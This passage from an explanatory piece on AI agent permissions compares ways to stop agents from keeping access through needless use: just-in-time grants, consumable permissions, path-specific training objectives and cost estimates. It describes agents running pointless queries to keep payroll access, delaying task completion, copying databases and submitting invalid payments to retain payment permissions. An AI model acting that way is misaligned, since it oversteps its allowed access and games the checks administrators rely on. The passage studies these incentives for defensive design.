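Per-task access, which companies often call just-in-time access, goes further and removes the link between past use and future access. The finance agent would get the payroll permission when the reporting system opened the quarterly report and lose it when the report was finished. A query on day 89 wouldn't affect its access on day 92, so the agent would have no reason to run one just to keep the permission.

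*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system of this kind for coding agents. Before each task, someone writes a contract that lists the files and tools the agent starts with, the extra ones it may request, and the events that end each grant. In one task, the agent has to pass a new setting from one file to another. It starts with access to the first file and can request the second. PORTICO grants the request because the contract allows it, and removes the access once the tests pass. Only trusted events, such as a test result, can end a grant, so the agent's claim that it has finished or still needs the file has no effect. Once a grant has ended, the agent can get it back only after a new trusted event, such as a person's approval.

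Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never ended it. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent then tried to reuse its old access, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. That difference follows almost directly from the design, so the results on failed tasks are more informative.

In a larger set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. In another set, based on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42, compared with all 42 when grants stayed open until the end of the task. Some grants ended too early, some contracts provided no trusted way to reopen them, and some agents didn't request a new grant. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts took to write. Writing them could be the largest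 burden for a company with hundreds of kinds of task.

Checking access at every action can add little delay. The system in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* checks each approval when an action takes effect, which added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

Delay is a bigger problem if a person has to approve each grant. In the starting case, the agent needs the permission an average of 0.9 times per 90 days. Under a 90-day idle window, an agent that never runs needless queries waits an average of about 7 minutes per 90 days for lost access to be restored. If it has to make a new 20-minute request for every task, it waits 18 minutes. If the system can instead grant access automatically from the task record in one minute, it waits 0.9 minutes.

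An agent with per-task access can still misbehave. It might put off the event that ends its access, for example by leaving a test unfinished, or copy the whole payroll database while it can. Limiting the number of uses helps prevent the copying. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes permissions that are consumed when used, the reverse of a use-it-or-lose-it rule. If the finance agent may query the payroll database only once, an unnecessary query leaves it unable to write the report.

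Such limits can block legitimate work. In Agenra, a failed attempt also uses up the permission, so an agent that may send one email can't retry after the mail server fails. Making a permission broader can also block work. Suppose an agent has one permission to delete file B and another to delete file A, and the system checks them in that order and uses the first that fits. If an administrator widens the file B permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B.

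The table compares the criteria in the starting case, with everything in minutes.

| Criterion | Value of keeping the permission | Cost of keeping it without need | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one use | 11.9 | 1 | Unneeded permissions survive |
| 12 uses | 11.9 | 12 | Removes most rarely needed permissions |
| Necessary use | 11.9 | Effort of inventing a task | Someone must judge uses |
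| Statement of need | 11.9 | Possibly under 1 | Reviewers may approve everything |
| One use, 10% audited, F = 50 | 11.9 | 6 | Too few audits to deter |
| One use, 25% audited, F = 50 | 11.9 | 13.5 | Review work and wrongful penalties |
| One use, re-grant takes 1.5 minutes | 0.9 | 1 | Attackers may get re-grants too |
| Access for one task | 0 from past use | No past use will do it | Some tasks lose access too early |

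### Changing what the agent tries to achieve

Developers could leave the rule alone and train the agent not to exploit it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this with a path-specific objective, which counts an action's benefits only when they come through approved paths in a causal diagram.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1 and taking the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, training evaluates each action as though the person were still in the way, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent can take the short path.

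For the finance agent on day 89, training would evaluate the query as though the permission would lapse whether or not the agent ran it. Running the query would score −21 (−1 for the query and −20 for the re-grant) and not running it would score −20, so the agent would not run the query. If a real task happened to renew the permission, the agent could still use it for the report.

The designers must choose what to assume about the permission. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, predicting how things would normally change, or freezing them as they are. Each removes the incentive, but with freezing, the agent would plan as though it would still have access on day 92, so it might not warn anyone that the report could be late. Predicting the lapse works better, and it is unusually easy for permissions because the company wrote the rule.

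If success through retained access never counts, the agent gains nothing from honestly asking an administrator to extend its permission. The designers should therefore exclude only success that comes from keeping access through the usage log, and still count success that comes from keeping it through an administrator's decision.

The method requires a correct causal diagram, and when effects unfold over many steps, developers generally need a simulation because they can't estimate the effects from experiments alone. It also removes only the agent's motive to influence renewal. When Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated article recommender, it slowed the change in users' tastes, but tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random. Similarly, an agent that uses an administrator tool out of habit would keep renewing its access without trying to. The method also wouldn't stop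 an agent from running a weekly query that an engineer told it to run.

The training method in *MONA* (2025), described earlier, has a similar effect. *MONA* proves that the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the state its action immediately produces, but not over later states, such as still having access on day 92.

### When the simple rule is good enough

All these alternatives take work, and a use-it-or-lose-it rule can be worthwhile even if people game it. Suppose a company's agents hold 1,000 permissions that nobody needs, and someone keeps 100 of them active with one harmless query every 90 days. The rule removes the other 900. With the earlier figures, each unneeded permission causes an expected loss of 0.3 minutes a day, so removing 900 saves 24,300 minutes over 90 days. Each of the 100 queries uses up 3 minutes, including the harm to other people. If the rule also wrongly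 removes 100 needed permissions, re-granting them takes another 2,000 minutes. The company is still about 22,000 minutes better off than with no rule, and the rule would stop being worthwhile only if people kept more than 830 of the 1,000 permissions active.

The rule also works best on permissions that nobody cares about. A forgotten agent has no engineer to protect its access, and usually no task that would give it a reason to do so. The exception is a renewal script that keeps running after its author has left, so each scheduled query should have a named owner who must periodically confirm it.

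Old access is dangerous. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving earlier approvals in place raised the success rate of attacks on agents by up to 35.1 percentage points. *AI Security* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a 2025 breach of Salesloft Drift, a marketing service with an AI chat agent, in which attackers used stolen access tokens, many of them months old, to reach data at more than 700 organisations.

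That breach is better evidence for fixed expiry than for an idle window. An idle window revokes only unused tokens, and Kolhe, who works for the identity-management company Okta, gives the tokens' age but not when they were last used. Kolhe also cites an estimate that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are last needed, so a 90-day idle window would not shorten the average case.

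The simple rule is a poor choice when needless use is itself harmful. In the example of 1,000 permissions, the rule's advantage disappears if each of the 100 needless uses does about 220 minutes' worth of harm. A mistaken payment or a deleted customer record could easily do more. Since some logs count refused attempts as use, an agent might keep a payment permission by submitting an invalid payment. No money would move, but the agent would keep a dangerous permission with almost no effort.

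Private data, such as the payroll database, belongs in the same group because each needless query makes another copy of people's salaries that someone could leak. For payments, deletion and private data, per-task access with a limit on uses is worth the trouble of writing contracts and the occasional failed task. The simple rule is probably enough for public documentation or a list of office equipment, where a needless query every 90 days does little harm.
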